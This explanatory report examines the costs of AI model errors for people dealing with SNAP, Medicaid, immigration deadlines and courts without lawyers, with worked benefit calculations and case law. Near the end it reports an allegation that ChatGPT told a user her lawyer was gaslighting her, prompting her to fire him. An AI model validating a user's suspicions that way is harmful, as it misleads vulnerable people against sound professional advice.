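No published study seems to measure how often people catch an assistant's mistakes about benefits or law and compare the results by literacy. Yazan and colleagues' experiment comes closest. When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher "chatbot literacy" gave more accurate answers. But the researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with AI and chatbots, not by testing how well they read. Two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the questions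 were not about their own lives.

Without such a study, the catch rates of 60% and 30% in the example with Groups A and B remain guesses, and both may be too high. If people rarely recognize a mistake unaided, the catch rate is roughly the share of wrong answers they check, multiplied by the share of those checks that reveal the mistake. If both groups check 40% of wrong answers, but checking reveals half of the mistakes for Group A and a quarter for Group B, the catch rates would be 20% and 10%.

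With the same error and correction rates as before, Group A would have 80 uncorrected mistakes instead of 40, and Group B would have 135 instead of 105. Group B would then have 1.7 times as many as Group A, instead of 2.6 times. If everyone checked twice as often but no more effectively, Group A's total would fall by 20 and Group B's by 15. A warning to verify important information could therefore help both groups and still widen the relative gap between them.

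## What a wrong answer costs in a benefits or immigration case

An uncaught mistake about benefits usually costs money, which an agency can sometimes pay back. In an immigration case, someone can lose the right to stay in the country because of a mistake, and some of these mistakes are nearly impossible to reverse.

### One family's food money

Suppose a mother with two children, aged six and nine, earns $1,500 a month and spends $900 on rent and utilities. SNAP pays the difference between a maximum amount and 30% of a household's net income, which is the share the household is expected to spend on food. For three people, the maximum is $808 a month in most of the country, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memo listing the amounts for the year starting October 2026.

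The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) explains how to calculate net income by subtracting 20% of earnings, then a standard deduction of $217, then any housing costs above half of what remains, up to $769. The table does this for her current pay and for her pay after a raise of $300 a month, both if she reports the raise and if she doesn't.

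| | Earns $1,500 | Earns $1,800, reported | Earns $1,800, raise unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 20% earnings deduction | $1,200 | $1,440 | $1,500 |
| After the standard deduction | $983 | $1,223 | $1,283 |
| Housing costs above half of that | $408.50 | $288.50 | $258.50 |
| Net income | $574.50 | $934.50 | $1,024.50 |
| Monthly benefit by the state's calculation | $635 | $527 | $500 |

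If an assistant wrongly tells her that people with jobs can't get SNAP, she loses $635 for every month she believes it. Over a year that is $7,620, or 42% of what she earns. SNAP generally pays from the date of the application, so she can't recover that money by applying later.

Now suppose she does get SNAP, and her pay rises to $1,800. Many households don't have to report a raise like this before their next review. But her state has put her on "change reporting", a stricter system with a threshold of $150 a month. If an assistant gives her the more common rule, she won't report the raise.

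She should now be getting $527, so she receives $108 too much each month. But under *Claims against households* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a household that fails to report earnings on time loses the 20% deduction on those earnings. The state therefore calculates that she should have received only $500, and after six months she owes $810 instead of $648.

Believing a chatbot would presumably count as an honest misunderstanding, which the regulation calls an "inadvertent household error". The state can recover such a debt by withholding 10% of her monthly benefit, or $10 if that is more. She would lose about $53 a month for a little over 15 months. If the state concluded she had hidden the raise on purpose, it could withhold 20% and disqualify her for a year. Every adult in the household owes the debt, so a grandmother who shared their food budget would owe it too, even if she never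 saw the chatbot's answer.

A state may reduce the debt if the household is unlikely to be able to repay it within three years, but this mother probably could. California also reduces some of these debts for households with an elderly or disabled member, according to CalFresh Guide's *Overissued because of a mistake the household made*.

Missed paperwork is a more common problem. Guarino explains that about 200,000 of the 5 million people who use Propel's app each month have their SNAP deposits interrupted, mostly around a renewal or the report that most recipients file about six months after one. The right fix depends on the state. California lets people file that report a month late and still get their benefits back. An assistant that told this mother to reapply instead of filing the late report could cost her up to another month's benefits, or $635.

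Errors about appeals can be harder to spot. People have 90 days to ask for a hearing about a SNAP decision. But someone who wants to keep receiving the old amount until the hearing usually has to ask before the cut takes effect, which may be only ten days after the notice. The answer "You have 90 days" is true but omits the deadline that matters most to someone with no other food money. If the state wrongly cut this family off and the hearing took two months, acting on that answer would leave them $1,270 short in the meantime. Asking early also has a risk, because the family would have to repay the extra benefits if they lost.

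People who are told to repay benefits may well ask an assistant what to do. Vals AI found that models averaged 74.2% on overpayment questions and 41.5% on fraud questions, but there were only four and six of these questions, respectively.

### New rules make old advice more expensive

The July 2025 law that raised SNAP's age limit for work requirements, known as H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, also changed which other groups must meet them. The Congressional Research Service lists the main changes. The time limit now applies to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. The law ended the exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had been in foster care. States can now get a waiver for an area only if unemployment there is above 10%, with more flexibility for Alaska and Hawaii.

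In 2024, before the law, about 7.9 million SNAP recipients were in the groups that the time limit now covers, although some would qualify for other exemptions. Only a quarter of those in households without children had jobs.

Before the law changed, an assistant could be vague about work rules with a homeless veteran without harming him. If it now tells him that veterans are exempt, he may lose SNAP after three months. He can regain the benefit by working or training for at least 20 hours a week over a 30-day period, but someone sleeping in a shelter may find that hard to arrange quickly.

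The rules for immigrants changed more sharply, and the government's explanation of them also changed. Refugees and people with asylum could get SNAP until H.R. 1 immediately ended their eligibility. The law limited SNAP mainly to citizens, green card holders, and certain people from Cuba, Haiti and some Pacific island nations. USDA issued guidance on the change in October 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA issues memo on the implementation of SNAP eligibility*, the guidance meant that refugees who later got green cards would generally have to wait another five years for SNAP.

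Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that USDA had misread the law (Washington Examiner, *Democrats in 21 states and DC sue Trump administration over SNAP cuts*). On December 9, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) said that refugees and people granted asylum do not have to wait five years after getting a green card.

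An assistant that followed the government's position exactly would have given refugees three different answers in 2025. In June, they could get SNAP. In November, they couldn't, and would generally have to wait five years after getting a green card. By late December, they still needed a green card, but the five-year wait was gone. A web search can still turn up the October reading. If the mother and children in the example were refugees who had just received green cards, and an assistant told them to wait five years, the advice could cost them $38,100 at today's rates over the full five years, though they would probably learn it was wrong sooner.

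From January 1, 2027, most states must require many adults aged 19 to 64 to show 80 hours a month of work, training or community service to qualify for Medicaid. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, explains that earning $580 a month also counts. A shop worker with irregular hours might qualify on pay in a month when she worked fewer than 80 hours. An assistant that mentioned only the hours rule could lead her to think she didn't qualify.

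A state that can't confirm that someone meets Medicaid's work requirement must give them 30 days to respond before removing them. They can reapply at any time, but applicants must have met the requirement for at least a month before applying. CMS projects that the rule will reduce enrollment by 2.3 million people in fiscal 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS issues interim final rule on Medicaid work requirements*. That would be a much smaller loss than during the Medicaid unwinding.

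Mistakes in one program can also affect the other. CMS's list of exemptions from the Medicaid rule includes people in SNAP households who are already subject to SNAP's work requirements. If bad advice causes such a person to lose SNAP, they may also lose the basis for their Medicaid exemption.

### Immigration mistakes that are hard or impossible to reverse

People facing deportation, legally called removal, have a right to a lawyer but generally have to find and pay for one themselves. Some cities, states and charities provide free lawyers, and courts have required the government to do so in narrow circumstances, such as for some detained people with serious mental disorders. Anyone still without a lawyer has to work out the deadlines alone, and the current deadlines are unusually confusing.

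Someone who loses before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department. In early December 2026 the deadline is 30 days, but for decisions on or after December 17, most people will have ten days (Lerner, 2026, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*). On November 23 the Board also ruled that it can't accept a late appeal, however good the reason. It had previously allowed exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, and the Justice Department had invoked that safeguard only six days earlier (Navarro, 2026, *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*). Federal courts may disagree with the Board, but few people without a lawyer can take the question to them.

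An assistant that searches the web could easily get this deadline wrong. The government first tried to introduce the ten-day limit in March, and a court set it aside the day before it would have taken effect. Lerner, an immigration lawyer, warns that the government's online regulations still show ten days. An Immigrant Legal Resource Center leaflet for immigrants (2026) gives ten days for decisions from March 9. Judges may have been confused too. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* describes a memo in which the head of the immigration courts instructed judges not to tell people they had only ten days.

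Until December 17, an assistant that wrongly gives the appeal deadline as ten days will lead most people to file early, which does little harm. But someone who asks on day 15 may conclude that it is too late and give up. After the change, the dangerous answer will be "30 days", which appears in years of web pages and training data. A person who believed it and filed on day 20 would lose the appeal.

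People seeking asylum generally must apply within a year of arriving in the United States, with exceptions for changed or extraordinary circumstances. Someone who misses this deadline can still ask for "withholding of removal", but this is harder to win and doesn't lead to a green card. They may also have less time to appeal, because the new rule keeps the 30-day appeal period for many asylum seekers, but not for those whom the judge turned down for applying late.

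Choosing the wrong form can be just as serious. A person who moves while in removal proceedings has to tell the immigration court on one form and the immigration service on another. An assistant that mentions only the immigration service's form leaves the court with the old address. The person may then miss the notice of a hearing, and the judge can order removal in their absence.

Recent decisions have made this mistake more serious. Law360's *BIA Scraps Precedent Limiting In Absentia Removal Orders* reports that officials can now rely on the last address on file, even if the notice never reached the person. Colon (2026), in *U.S. Immigration Appeals Board Tightens Rules on Reopening Deportation Orders*, reports that in October the Board also tightened the rules for reopening such orders.

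Wrong travel advice can also do lasting damage. Someone who leaves the country while waiting for a green card usually abandons the application unless they got permission first. Someone who leaves after being in the country unlawfully for more than 180 days can be banned from returning for three years, or for ten if they were there unlawfully for a year or more. Telling someone they can visit a parent abroad may therefore be good advice for one person and disastrous for another, and the assistant can't tell which without asking about their immigration history. Waivers exist, but they are hard to get, and a person who has already left has to apply from abroad.

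A person who falsely claims to be a US citizen, for example to get a job, can be barred for life from getting a green card, with few exceptions. AI agents that guess at missing answers on forms are therefore especially dangerous for immigrants.

Small inconsistencies matter most in asylum cases, where many people have little evidence beyond their own story. US law lets judges find an applicant not credible because of an inconsistency that isn't central to the claim. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan whose written application did not match her interviews. She had described going through an event alone, but a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". The court denied her asylum. People who need a translation tool often can't read English well enough to catch a mistake like this.

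An applicant can correct a bad translation later, but a judge may see the correction as another change to the story. An assistant that polishes someone's account could cause the same problem by adding a plausible date or smoothing over a gap.

### How few AI cases are known

The Afghan woman's case involved a translation tool, not a chatbot. Nobody seems to count the cases in which someone lost a benefit or an immigration status because of an AI assistant, and only a few well-known cases come close to fitting that description.

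In 2025 a British tribunal found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had relied on cases that did not exist or were irrelevant, apparently after using ChatGPT or something similar. The sisters lost their appeal, although it isn't clear that they would have won with a better-prepared lawyer. The same year, an Australian business speaker on his way to a conference in Chile could not board his flight because he had no visa, which ChatGPT had told him he didn't need. He missed the trip, but his home and safety were not at stake.

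For benefits, the closest evidence is unverified accounts, such as the Reddit post in which ChatGPT wrongly treated caregiver grants as income. The lack of stronger evidence doesn't show that harm is rare, because a family that never applies for SNAP leaves no file, and an immigration judge who dismisses a late appeal has little reason to ask where the person got the deadline. Estimates of the total harm from AI errors in these systems are therefore mostly guesswork.

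### When the government itself gave the wrong advice

People might reasonably expect protection if they relied on an official. US courts rarely provide it when money is at stake.

In 1974 Ann Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she could get a benefit for parents caring for the children of a worker who had died. He wrongly told her no. He also didn't suggest that she apply anyway, as staff were supposed to do under the agency's manual when people were unsure whether they qualified. When she applied about a year later, she received 12 months of back pay, the most the law allowed. If she had applied when she first asked, her benefits would have started about a year earlier. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't recover the benefits for that earlier year because she had not filed the required written application in 1974.

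Charles Richmond's case more closely resembles the problem of outdated AI advice. Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an old form and a rule that Congress had already changed. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows the government to pay only what Congress has authorized, so an official's mistake can't entitle someone to a payment that the law forbids.

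The argument for these decisions is that officials could otherwise change the law by misstating it, and taxpayers would pay for every mistake. The argument against them is that the government is much better able than a welder or a mother to prevent such mistakes and absorb their cost. Congress partly accepted the second argument for Social Security. If someone doesn't apply because "any officer or employee" of the agency gave them wrong information, the agency can now treat them as having applied on the day they received that information. Hansen might well have won under that rule. SNAP doesn't seem to have an equivalent.

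States also recover SNAP overpayments that they caused. If the mother in the example had reported her raise and a caseworker had forgotten to enter it, she would still have to repay $648, at the same 10% a month. Her only financial advantage would be keeping the 20% deduction. A state can recover overpayments from up to six years before it discovered the problem. When it has underpaid a household, it generally has to restore no more than 12 months of benefits, minus anything the household owes, under the rule in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

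In Britain, the government can recover all overpayments of universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, even when its own staff caused them. The rules for several older benefits were less harsh and protected many people who had done nothing wrong. Officials waive a debt only in exceptional circumstances, such as when repayment would seriously harm someone's health or welfare.

Courts occasionally help. In 2023 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in trying to recover more than £8,000 from a disabled woman known as K. Officials had assured her that her payments were correct when she asked. Her case is an exception. It depended on clear assurances from officials, and most people in debt to the government can't bring a case in the High Court.

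British claimants have little protection if an official wrongly discourages them from applying. The government can backdate universal credit by at most a month, for reasons such as illness or a failure of the online system. The rules for some older benefits also allowed backdating when an official had led someone to believe that a claim would fail, but the universal credit rules do not. Claimants can ask for compensation for poor administration, but the payment is discretionary.

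### Whether an agency's chatbot changes this

A commercial chatbot doesn't speak for the government, so someone who relies on one has an even weaker case against the agency than Hansen or Richmond had. It is harder to say whether a benefits agency is bound by its own chatbot's mistakes. There seems to be no reported decision on this, but the reasoning in *Richmond* would apply just as well to a chatbot as to a Navy clerk.

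People misled by a chatbot might even be worse off than people misled by staff. The Social Security rule protects people who received wrong information from an officer or employee. A chatbot is neither, though a claimant could argue that employees were responsible for what it wrote. In Britain, if a chatbot told users to check its answers, a court would probably give those answers less weight than the assurances K received from officials.

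A person can save a chatbot conversation with the date and the exact words, which makes it better evidence than Hansen's oral conversation. But better proof would not have helped Hansen or Richmond, because the courts accepted that officials had given them bad advice and still ruled against them.

The SNAP regulation defines an agency error as an overpayment caused by something the state did or failed to do. If a state's own chatbot told the mother not to report her raise, and she had saved the answer, she could argue that the state caused the overpayment. In the example, winning that argument would reduce her debt from $810 to $648.

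A chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people. Under SNAP law, if a state makes a "major systemic error" that causes many overpayments, USDA can stop it from collecting the money from households and charge the state instead, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. A faulty state chatbot might qualify, but USDA would decide, and the provision wouldn't help families who didn't apply because of the chatbot's answers.

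Private companies have less protection than government agencies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A traveler who loses a few hundred dollars because of an airline chatbot's error may therefore have a better chance of recovering the money than a mother who loses the same amount in food benefits because of a state chatbot's error.

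Congress or a state could change this by treating people as having applied on the day a government chatbot discouraged them from applying, and by canceling debts the chatbot caused. The cost would be modest if the chatbot was accurate. An agency that thought the cost would be too high would have a good reason not to launch the chatbot.

### The same loss with and without savings

Suppose a wrong answer costs a family like the one in the example two months of SNAP, or $1,270, and the state later repays it in full. If the family has $2,000 in savings, its balance falls to $730 and then returns to $2,000.

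The other family has nothing saved. It borrows $500 from a payday lender that charges $15 per $100 every two weeks, and it can't repay the loan until the state pays what it owes. After eight weeks the family has paid $300 in fees, which it doesn't get back when the state repays the full amount. It also had to do without the other $770 for two months, by eating less or paying the rent late. The formula from the first section counts both cases as corrected.

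SNAP's rules can limit how much a family has in savings. Most states no longer check savings, but in those that apply the federal limit, a household like this one can't have more than $3,000 in countable assets. That would cover less than five months of its lost benefits, even if the family spent it on nothing else.

The difference is starker in immigration cases, because money can determine whether anyone corrects the mistake at all. An appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals costs $1,030, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center. A family with savings can pay that and perhaps for a first consultation with a lawyer, but from December 17, a family without savings will usually have ten days to raise the money or ask the Board to waive the fee.

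## What a wrong answer costs a person without a lawyer in court

AI mistakes are easier to find in court than in a benefits office, because the opponent has a strong reason to look for them. The mistakes courts find are mostly fabricated citations, and a self-represented litigant who files them can lose an appeal and have to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. Other mistakes, such as one that leads a tenant to miss the deadline to answer an eviction suit, may do more harm overall, but the court file would rarely show that an assistant was involved.

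### How a fabricated citation can sink an appeal

A legal brief supports its arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually by name, volume and page number. A language model that writes a brief from memory can produce all of these for a decision that doesn't exist, or attach an invented rule to a real one. The result looks right to anyone who doesn't check it. The person without a lawyer signs and files the brief, and the opposing lawyer searches for the case and tells the judge it doesn't exist.

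This happened to Jeffrey Kotchka, who represented himself in a dispute over his mother's estate. He appealed after an Arizona court put his sister, Kim Dineen, in charge of it. Judge Brian Furuya wrote in the appeals court's July 15 decision, *In the Matter of the Estate of Gloria Dolores B. Acciavatti* (2026), that six of the eight legal citations in Kotchka's brief were deficient. Two of the cited cases did not exist, and some citations misstated what a real case had decided or used it for a principle it didn't support.

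The court ordered Kotchka to testify about the citations. He had used AI research tools and admitted that he had done nothing to check the results. He had not read the court's free guides for people without lawyers or used a public law library.

The court struck the false citations from Kotchka's brief, which left it without legal support. Arizona courts can refuse to consider arguments that a person has made no reasonable effort to support, so Kotchka lost the appeal. The court also ordered him to pay his sister's costs and the part of her legal fees that the false citations had caused.

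It is hard to tell how much of this loss the AI caused. Kotchka's brief also cited no evidence from the trial record, so he might well have lost anyway. The fees more clearly resulted from using AI. Someone with a strong case could lose far more, because a court that rejects an argument for lack of support doesn't decide whether the argument was right.

Kotchka could have limited the damage by correcting or withdrawing his brief after his sister's lawyers pointed out its false citations in theirs. He did neither, even after the hearing, and the court counted that against him. A person who struggles with legal English might not recognize such a warning in an opponent's brief.

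### Warnings, fines and lost cases

Other courts have been more lenient with financial penalties, but litigants can still lose their cases. In January 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals considered a dispute between a couple and a contractor in which the couple's brief cited 14 fabricated cases, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*. The court warned the couple but imposed no sanctions. It also refused to consider their arguments, so they lost the appeal, as Kotchka did, and a list of penalties would understate the harm to them.

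California's appeals courts seem to have become stricter about fabricated citations from people without lawyers. *No AI sanctions here* (2025), a post on a blog about Southern California appeals, describes a self-represented litigant who cited fictitious cases and received only a warning. *Sanctions*, a post on a California blog about legal fees, describes a published opinion from March 2026 in which another court warned that the ban on fabricated citations covers people without lawyers, but again imposed no sanction. In August a third court ordered a husband and wife to pay their opponent's legal fees for the appeal, and left the trial court to set the amount (California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026)). The couple had apologized, but *Appeal Sanctions*, a later post on the legal fees blog, reports that they damaged their credibility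 by contradicting themselves. These three decisions are weak evidence of a trend because different judges made them on different facts.

New York judges have been gentler. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counts at least 13 cases in about a year in which state judges responded to fake citations, quotes or other false information. Six involved people without lawyers, and judges did not impose big fines on them.

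Fines for self-represented litigants are still uncommon in the US. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports at least 24 since mid-2023, more than half of them since December 2025, using a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database had 294 US cases involving self-represented litigants from 2025 alone, so fewer than one in ten known cases led to a fine. The largest fine, over $66,000, went to a man who kept filing fake citations and duplicate motions after apologizing, in a lawsuit over internet domain names.

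Some judges try to prevent the problem. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes orders that require self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify their citations, and a few courts that ban generative AI.

### What the database of AI errors can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The number per quarter fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

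The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because he keeps adding older decisions. The database held 2,184 cases around October 10, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older.

Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and found that self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59%. In Britain, self-represented litigants account for 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), though he includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves.

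These shares don't show that people without lawyers make more mistakes, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only decisions in which a court discussed the AI use and, with few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on false material.

The database may leave out many filings with false citations. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzed about 4.6 million federal civil cases over roughly 21 years, or some 220,000 a year. People without lawyers brought or defended 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, and software detected AI-written text in 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026. If the 18% also holds for self-represented cases, roughly 6,600 complaints a year contain such text in federal courts alone. That is several times the 885 entries that Vaquill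 counted for all US courts since 2023. Many of these complaints may have cited no cases, but others may have contained false citations that nobody checked.

The people in the database may also be unusual. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented litigants in sanctions cases are "vexatious", meaning they keep bringing groundless cases. Such litigants may have little in common with a tenant who goes to court once in her life.

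The database does not record education, income or first language, so it can't show whether people who read poorly make more of these mistakes. Language comes up only when a judge mentions it. In one Canadian case, a landlord living in Mexico used ChatGPT to translate parts of Quebec's civil code, and the translation completely changed their meaning. He tried to repossess a rental property on that basis and lost. The tribunal accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation, and recommended that he get reliable legal advice in future.

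### Mistakes that leave no trace

False citations are becoming subtler. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Although these are harder to spot than a nonexistent case, a careful opponent can still find them. But when a person is wrong about what to file or when, the opponent often gains by keeping quiet.

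In California, most people who are sued have 30 days to respond, but a tenant facing eviction usually has only ten court days. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long she has to answer a lawsuit and doesn't mention that it is an eviction. If the assistant tells her 30 days, the landlord may win by default before she files anything, and the judge would see only that she never answered. She can ask the court to undo the judgment, but she may have lost her home by then.

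Debt cases carry a similar risk. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt suits and aim to win by default. Even people who respond can lose a good defense. In most states, the court will usually ignore the fact that a debt is too old to sue over unless the person being sued raises it. If an assistant drafts a neat reply that denies owing the money but leaves this out, the creditor's lawyer has no reason to mention it.

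Nobody seems to count such mistakes, and they may well outnumber fabricated citations. The people listed in Charlotin's database for a bad brief were able to write and file one. People who struggle to read a summons are probably more likely to file nothing, so the database may miss the people AI errors hurt most.

### Whether AI helps people bring and win cases

More people are going to federal court without a lawyer, and AI is a plausible reason. Shah and Levy found that the self-represented share of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, stayed at about 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8%. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise among plaintiffs. In Shah and Levy's data, the growth was in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is telling a clear story. There was almost none in patent or securities cases.

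Georgetown Law points out in its reply that household debt and late payments rose over the same period, and that federal agencies began bringing fewer cases on people's behalf in 2025. People with debts are also more likely to be in a foreclosure case than a patent dispute. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, but they find it hard to explain unless AI played some role.

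More people in court is a gain only if some of them benefit. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% afterward, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Fewer than 1% ended in a win in either period. Georgetown Law reads the same study more hopefully, because self-represented people lost about 6% less often and settled more. The two accounts are consistent if "lost" means a final judgment against the person, since a six-point fall in those judgments would match the combined three-point rises in dismissals and settlements. The extra settlements may have helped the people who got them, but the study doesn't show how much.

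Cohen-Sasson compared complaints with and without signs of AI-written text, and MLex reports these results:

| Outcome | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

He reports much higher win rates than Shah and Levy do, presumably because he defines a win differently. The comparison doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. If AI persuades people with weak claims to sue, AI-assisted cases will lose more often even if AI drafting helps each one. Detection software can also be wrong. Georgetown Law cites research in which such tools disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, so some people counted as AI users may just have limited English. But Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before modern chatbots.

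The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that one judge, Braswell, often understands people's arguments better when AI has helped write them, despite the errors. This could matter most to someone who has a good case but writes poorly.

Some people have also succeeded with AI's help. In 2025 NBC News reported on Lynn White, a California tenant who lost her eviction case at trial, then won on appeal with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity. The Reddit posts described earlier include other good outcomes. But Strom notes that no database tracks cases people won with AI, so the public record of failures is far more complete than that of successes.

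The federal studies also offer little evidence about most poor people's experience of court. Many are defendants in eviction or debt cases, mostly in state courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation. An assistant may help a defendant most by helping them file a proper answer on time.

### Should people without lawyers face the same rules?

Arizona's appeals court holds self-represented litigants to the same standards as lawyers, mainly because courts depend on people telling the truth about the law. In the court's view, excusing anyone who meant no harm would tolerate carelessness. Frank Emmert, a law professor quoted by The Indiana Lawyer, says that if courts only warn people, some will take the chance that nobody notices.

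Opponents also bear costs. A lawyer at Fisher Phillips, a firm that defends employers, told Strom that cases against self-represented litigants can cost 10% to 15% more than typical employment claims, partly because of the number of motions. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases generated far more activity in their first 180 days than before AI. By mid-2025, docket entries per court were up 158%, partly because there were more cases.

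An AI assistant's errors can also burden an opponent who has no lawyer. In a Canadian case in Charlotin's database, a woman named Simpson cited four nonexistent cases against a small business whose owner handled the dispute himself. He wasted hours trying to understand her arguments. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known the cases were fake, but ordered her to pay C$500 for his time.

The best argument for leniency is that checking an AI's answer is harder without a lawyer's tools. The Indiana court acknowledged that people without lawyers usually can't use Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. The Arizona court made a similar point and added that AI can give people false confidence. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford blames free and cheap AI tools and calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them".

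Unequal access is a weaker excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist than for misreading a real one, because anyone with an internet connection can search for a case name for free on Google Scholar or CourtListener. Kotchka probably wouldn't have found two of his citations there. To check the others, he would have had to find the right passage in a judge's opinion and understand it, which is hard for most people and much harder for someone with low literacy.

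The same penalty also hurts some people more than others. Vaquill found that among US cases involving lawyers that resulted in a payment, the median was $3,000. That would be two months' pay for the mother in the SNAP example, who earns $1,500 a month. The Arizona court partly allowed for such differences. It held that Kotchka's lack of training did not excuse him, but it considered this when choosing the sanction and charged him only the fees that the false citations caused.

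Courts could avoid some of these trade-offs by checking citations before anyone has to answer them. Charlotin has built an automated checker for fabricated references. If a clerk ran one on each new filing and returned those with nonexistent cases for correction, the litigant might keep a valid argument and the opponent would not have to pay a lawyer to find the error. The checker would have to be accurate, because a false alarm could delay someone who cited a real case and faces a deadline. It also would not catch defenses that the litigant failed to raise.

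### Who pays when the assistant is wrong

The person who files a false citation is responsible for it, but it is unsettled whether the company behind the assistant is too. The most closely watched American case, Nippon Life v. OpenAI, was still pending in federal court in Illinois in October 2026 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. Nippon, the insurer, alleges that she showed the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one of which contained a fabricated citation.

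Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that Nippon is seeking $10.3 million from OpenAI. The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law* lists Nippon's claims that ChatGPT interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practiced law without a license. OpenAI responded in May that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and can't practice law or have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract (Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026). Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool regardless of what the tool can know or intend.

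If Nippon's account is right, the fabricated citation did less damage than the advice to distrust a lawyer who had correctly explained the release. A perfect citation checker would not have prevented that advice. Stanford Law School's article argues that this was a design failure, because the system moved from giving legal information to giving legal advice.

A win for Nippon would also do little for people like Dela Torre. The insurer wants to recover its own losses, and she is not a plaintiff. A user who lost a valid claim because of a chatbot would have to bring a separate case, probably without a lawyer, and prove that the bad advice caused the loss. AI companies generally tell users in their terms of use not to treat answers as professional advice, which would make such a case harder to win.

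Nippon brought its unlicensed-practice claim under an Illinois law from the 1800s that bars unlicensed people from practicing law. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law barring corporations from providing legal services seems the better fit. These laws exempt people who represent themselves but not a friend who gives them legal advice. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the older law was meant to protect people from the mistakes of "pretenders". Lawyers also had a financial interest in such rules by the late 1800s, when corporations began competing with them for business.

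If courts applied these rules strictly to chatbots, companies might stop answering legal questions. That would protect some people from bad advice, but people whom legal aid has turned away would lose a source of help. Someone with money would call a lawyer instead. The same problem arises with a New York bill that, according to Strom, legislators were considering as of March 2026. It would ban legal advice from generative AI tools and let people sue the owners of chatbots that break the ban. A tenant could benefit from the right to sue over bad advice, but the ban would cover good advice too.

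Making companies pay only for wrong advice would avoid this problem, and a Canadian case against Air Canada shows how that can work. Jake Moffatt, a passenger, sued without a lawyer over the airline chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares. He had kept a screenshot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It didn't matter that another page on the airline's website had the correct rule. He won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

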